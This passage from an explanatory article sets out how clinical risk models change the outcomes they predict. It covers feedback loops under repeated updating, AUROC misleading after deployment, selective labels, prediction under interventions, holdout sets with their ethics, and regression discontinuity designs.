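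To study repeated updates, Liley and colleagues write each model's prediction for a given kind of patient as a function of the previous model's prediction, $\rho_{e+1} = h(\rho_e)$. A higher prediction leads to more treatment and therefore a lower observed risk, so $h$ slopes downwards. It has exactly one fixed point, where the prediction equals the risk it produces.

- If the slope at the fixed point is −1 or steeper, the predictions never settle unless they start there. They end up alternating between two values.
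- If treatment responds only mildly to the score, and risk only mildly to treatment, the predictions converge on the fixed point.

For example, suppose that doctors treat more intensively as the prediction rises, so that dialysis patients with a prediction of $z$ have an actual risk of $0.30 - 0.5z$. Successive models would predict 30%, 15%, 22.5% and 18.75%, and settle at 20%. The final model would be perfectly calibrated while in use, but 20% of the patients would deteriorate, compared with 15% under the original model. If the treatment were twice as effective, the risk would be $0.30 - z$, and the predictions would alternate between 30% and 0% forever.

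The proof assumes that each update learns the current risk perfectly, that nothing else changes, and that treatment changes smoothly with the score. A fixed alarm threshold violates the last assumption. In the dialysis example, the observed risk drops from 30% to 15% at the threshold and no prediction equals the risk it produces, so the predictions can't stop alternating. Liley and colleagues also give a counterexample in which a better-fitting method performs worse once the hospital uses it, which could lead staff to reject the better method.

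### Good discrimination with worse outcomes

The AUROC is misleading here too. The repaired model has an AUROC of 0.59 before the alerts. When the alerts halve the dialysis patients' risk, these patients become harder to tell from everyone else, and the AUROC falls to 0.52. After the update stops the alerts, the AUROC returns to 0.59 because 15 more patients deteriorate.

A model can even discriminate better because it harms patients, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their example, a cancer centre gives all its end-stage patients radiotherapy and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and then treats only patients with good predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond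 better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit.

In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing ones survive for six months, and the AUROC is 0.60. If only the patients with slow-growing tumours get radiotherapy, only 20 of those with fast-growing tumours survive. That is 20 more deaths, yet the AUROC rises to 0.71.

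The formal result covers a simple case in which doctors treated either everyone or no one before the model was deployed. The model then divides patients by one yes-or-no feature, doctors treat only one of the two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. In this case, if treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, the AUROC can't fall after deployment. Deployment is harmful if it withdraws treatment from a group that benefits or gives it to a group that doesn't tolerate it. Only one group's treatment changes, so the direction of the change in AUROC shows whether that group did better or worse.

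| Whom doctors treat after deployment | Whom they treated before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the top row and the dialysis example in the bottom row. In simulations, some models were harmful even without extreme treatment effects, and in some cases the AUROC rose by more than 0.1. How well a model discriminated before deployment did not affect whether it did harm.

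A real hospital can't rely on this table alone, because doctors usually treat some patients before a model is deployed, models use many inputs, and a new kind of patient can also change the AUROC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for judging past deployments that nobody evaluated properly. For new deployments, they prefer a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

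Calibration doesn't solve the problem. The same paper proves that a model calibrated on data from both before and after deployment either changed no treatment decisions or changed them only for patients for whom the treatment makes no difference. A model that helps patients by changing their treatment must therefore be miscalibrated on one of the two datasets, as the repaired model was when 15% of dialysis patients deteriorated instead of the predicted 30%. A hospital that recalibrates whenever predictions and outcomes diverge may be removing the benefit. However, miscalibration doesn't show that a model is helping patients, because a new laboratory machine can also cause it.

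### Outcomes that nobody looked for

A model can also determine which outcomes enter the records, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose a different model decides which patients get a scan for a blood clot in the lungs. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have a clot. The model flags 200 patients, and the scans find clots in 60 of them. The other 40 patients with clots are among the 800 who don't get a scan.

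The records now contain 60 clots, all in flagged patients, so the model's measured sensitivity is 100%, although its true sensitivity is 60%. Leaving out the unscanned patients doesn't correct the estimate, since only flagged patients remain. Counting the unscanned patients as healthy can also make an updated model worse. If 25 of the 40 missed clots were in patients who had recently had surgery, the updated model would learn that such patients don't get clots unless something else leads to a scan.

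Unlike outcomes lost when patients move to another hospital, these are missing because of the model's own score, so the clots it misses are the cases most likely to go unrecorded. Doctors will find a few later, when a patient gets worse and they order a scan anyway. To estimate how many clots the model missed, the hospital could scan a random 80 of the 800 unflagged patients. It would expect to find about four clots, which would give an estimate of 40 among all 800, with a 95% interval from roughly 11 to 98. The other 76 or so patients scanned would be exposed to radiation without having a clot.

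### Recording treatments

If treatment has altered the outcomes, the hospital could record who got which treatment and predict each patient's risk with and without treatment. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) recommends this approach, called "prediction under interventions", and shows why simpler ways of handling treatment fail.

Adding treatment as an input isn't enough. PREDICT, a heart risk model built on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, includes the use of blood pressure drugs. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes these drugs, it estimates a five-year risk of 15%. Changing the input to "no drugs" lowers the estimate to 11%, but stopping the drugs would not protect her. The estimate falls because people who take them tend to have a history of high blood pressure, which the model doesn't include.

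Fitting the model only to untreated patients has the same flaw. Suppose doctors respond to 60 of the 100 dialysis alerts, choosing the patients who look sickest. Without treatment, those 60 patients would have had a risk of 40%, while the 40 left untreated have a risk of 15%. A model fitted to the untreated patients would predict a risk of 15% for the whole group, although the group's true risk without treatment is 30%.

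Ignoring the effect of treatment can be just as dangerous, even when the data predate any model. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model meant to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. It predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. Sending them home based on that prediction would have removed the care that kept their risk low.

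A valid estimate requires the hospital to record when treatments start and stop, and everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. No test on the same data can confirm that the hospital recorded all of these influences. The estimate also requires similar patients with and without the treatment. If doctors respond to every alert, there are no untreated dialysis patients to learn from. Even detailed records may not show whether a doctor acted because of the score or because the patient looked ill.

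### Withholding the score from a random group

A more reliable way to learn the risk without alerts is to withhold the score from some patients at random and update the model only on them. Doctors treat these patients as they would if the model didn't exist. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, work out how many patients this should involve. If $n$ of $N$ patients get no score, the total cost is

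$$\ell(n) = k_1 n + k_2(n)\,(N-n)$$

where $k_1$ is the average cost of a patient without a score and $k_2(n)$ the average cost of a patient whose score comes from a model fitted to $n$ cases. More cases make the model better, but each adds less than the one before, so there is a best size between none and all.

They also consider how much the yearly cost exceeds that of a perfect score in a changing population. They prove that this excess grows no faster than $N^{2/3}$ with a well-chosen holdout set, but at least in proportion to $N$ with naive updating or no updating. With a thousand times as many patients, the excess would be about a hundred times as large with holdout sets and a thousand times as large without them. The proof assumes that a more accurate score always leads to better outcomes, and that doctors don't apply what they learn about the score's behavior to patients without a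 score.

The hospital in the example is at the small end of this scale. If it withholds the score from a random fifth of patients, 20 dialysis patients per thousand admissions go without alerts, and six of them deteriorate instead of three. Naive updating causes more harm, with an average of 7.5 extra deteriorations. But 20 patients are too few to estimate the risk reliably. There is about a 24% chance that four or fewer deteriorate, and then the update would estimate a risk of 20% or less and stop the alerts anyway. Collecting 100 such patients would take 5,000 admissions and lead to 15 extra deteriorations.

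Whether a hospital may withhold a model's score from some patients depends on the outcome being predicted. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, compare two models. SPARRA predicts emergency admissions in Scotland over the next year, and family doctors consider its score alongside many other factors, so withholding it would probably do little immediate harm. A missed alert from the Epic Sepsis Model can be fatal within hours, and they call withholding its score a gross violation of research ethics, with or without consent. The deterioration model is much closer to the Epic model than to SPARRA.

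Asking for volunteers would respect patients' wishes, but volunteers differ from other patients, so the updated model would be biased. Randomizing whole hospitals or regions gives neighbours the same care but creates differences between places. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues go further than Chislett and colleagues and argue that it is often unethical *not* to withhold scores, because the alternatives make the scores inaccurate for everyone. The two papers share two authors, and both accept that some scores are too important to withhold. This restricts the method most in severe cases, where hospitals need it most because an inaccurate score does the most harm.

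### Using only data from silent running

A hospital that can't withhold alerts can adapt the model on data collected before it switched the alerts on. Liley and colleagues consider naive updating appropriate when no one acts on the score, as in a silent run. However, patients get no alerts until enough data have accumulated.

These data also go out of date, and once the alerts are on, the hospital can't collect more without switching them off, which would mean withholding the score from everyone. Running the frozen original silently beside the adapted model, as the previous section recommended, doesn't solve this, because both are now evaluated against outcomes that the adapted model's alerts have changed. A model that gave dialysis patients a 30% risk would look worse in that comparison than one that gave them 15%. The same problem arises when a hospital that acted on the alerts of Epic's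 first sepsis model trains the second on its own past patients.

### Comparing patients on either side of the threshold

Hospitals can also use a method called regression discontinuity to estimate the alerts' effect without randomizing patients. If staff get an alert whenever a patient's score exceeds 20%, patients at 19% and 21% are nearly alike except that only the latter trigger an alert. The difference in their outcomes therefore estimates the alert's effect. The method normally requires a fixed model and threshold, because updating either one lets earlier patients' outcomes influence who gets treatment later.

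Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) remove this restriction in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models*. For each patient, they compute the scores that every version of the model would have given, then compare patients whose full sets of scores are similar. They tested this on 3,000 simulated patients in a programme to prevent heart disease. When only the threshold changed, they estimated that a referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points (95% interval 19.3 to 28.8), and the true figure was 24.7. When the model itself was recalibrated every 100 patients, the estimated effect on heart disease was 13.2 points (3.9 to 22.5), and the true effect was 9.0.

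So far, the evidence comes only from simulations. The method applies to patients near the threshold, and the effect could be different for those far above it. The method also fails if doctors can adjust the inputs to get the alert they want. But model updates can make the comparison easier, because similar patients get treatment under one version and not under another. In the dialysis example, the alternation between 15 and 30 deteriorations is evidence that the treatment works, if nothing else changed between the periods. The staff can see this only if they have kept the older outcomes and every version of the model with its dates of use.

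As a simpler check before any update, the hospital can use its existing records to see whether predictions exceed outcomes only among patients who triggered an alert. If so, treatment is a likely explanation, and the hospital should keep the risk estimated from the silent run for those patients. If predictions are also too high for patients without alerts, something else has probably changed as well.
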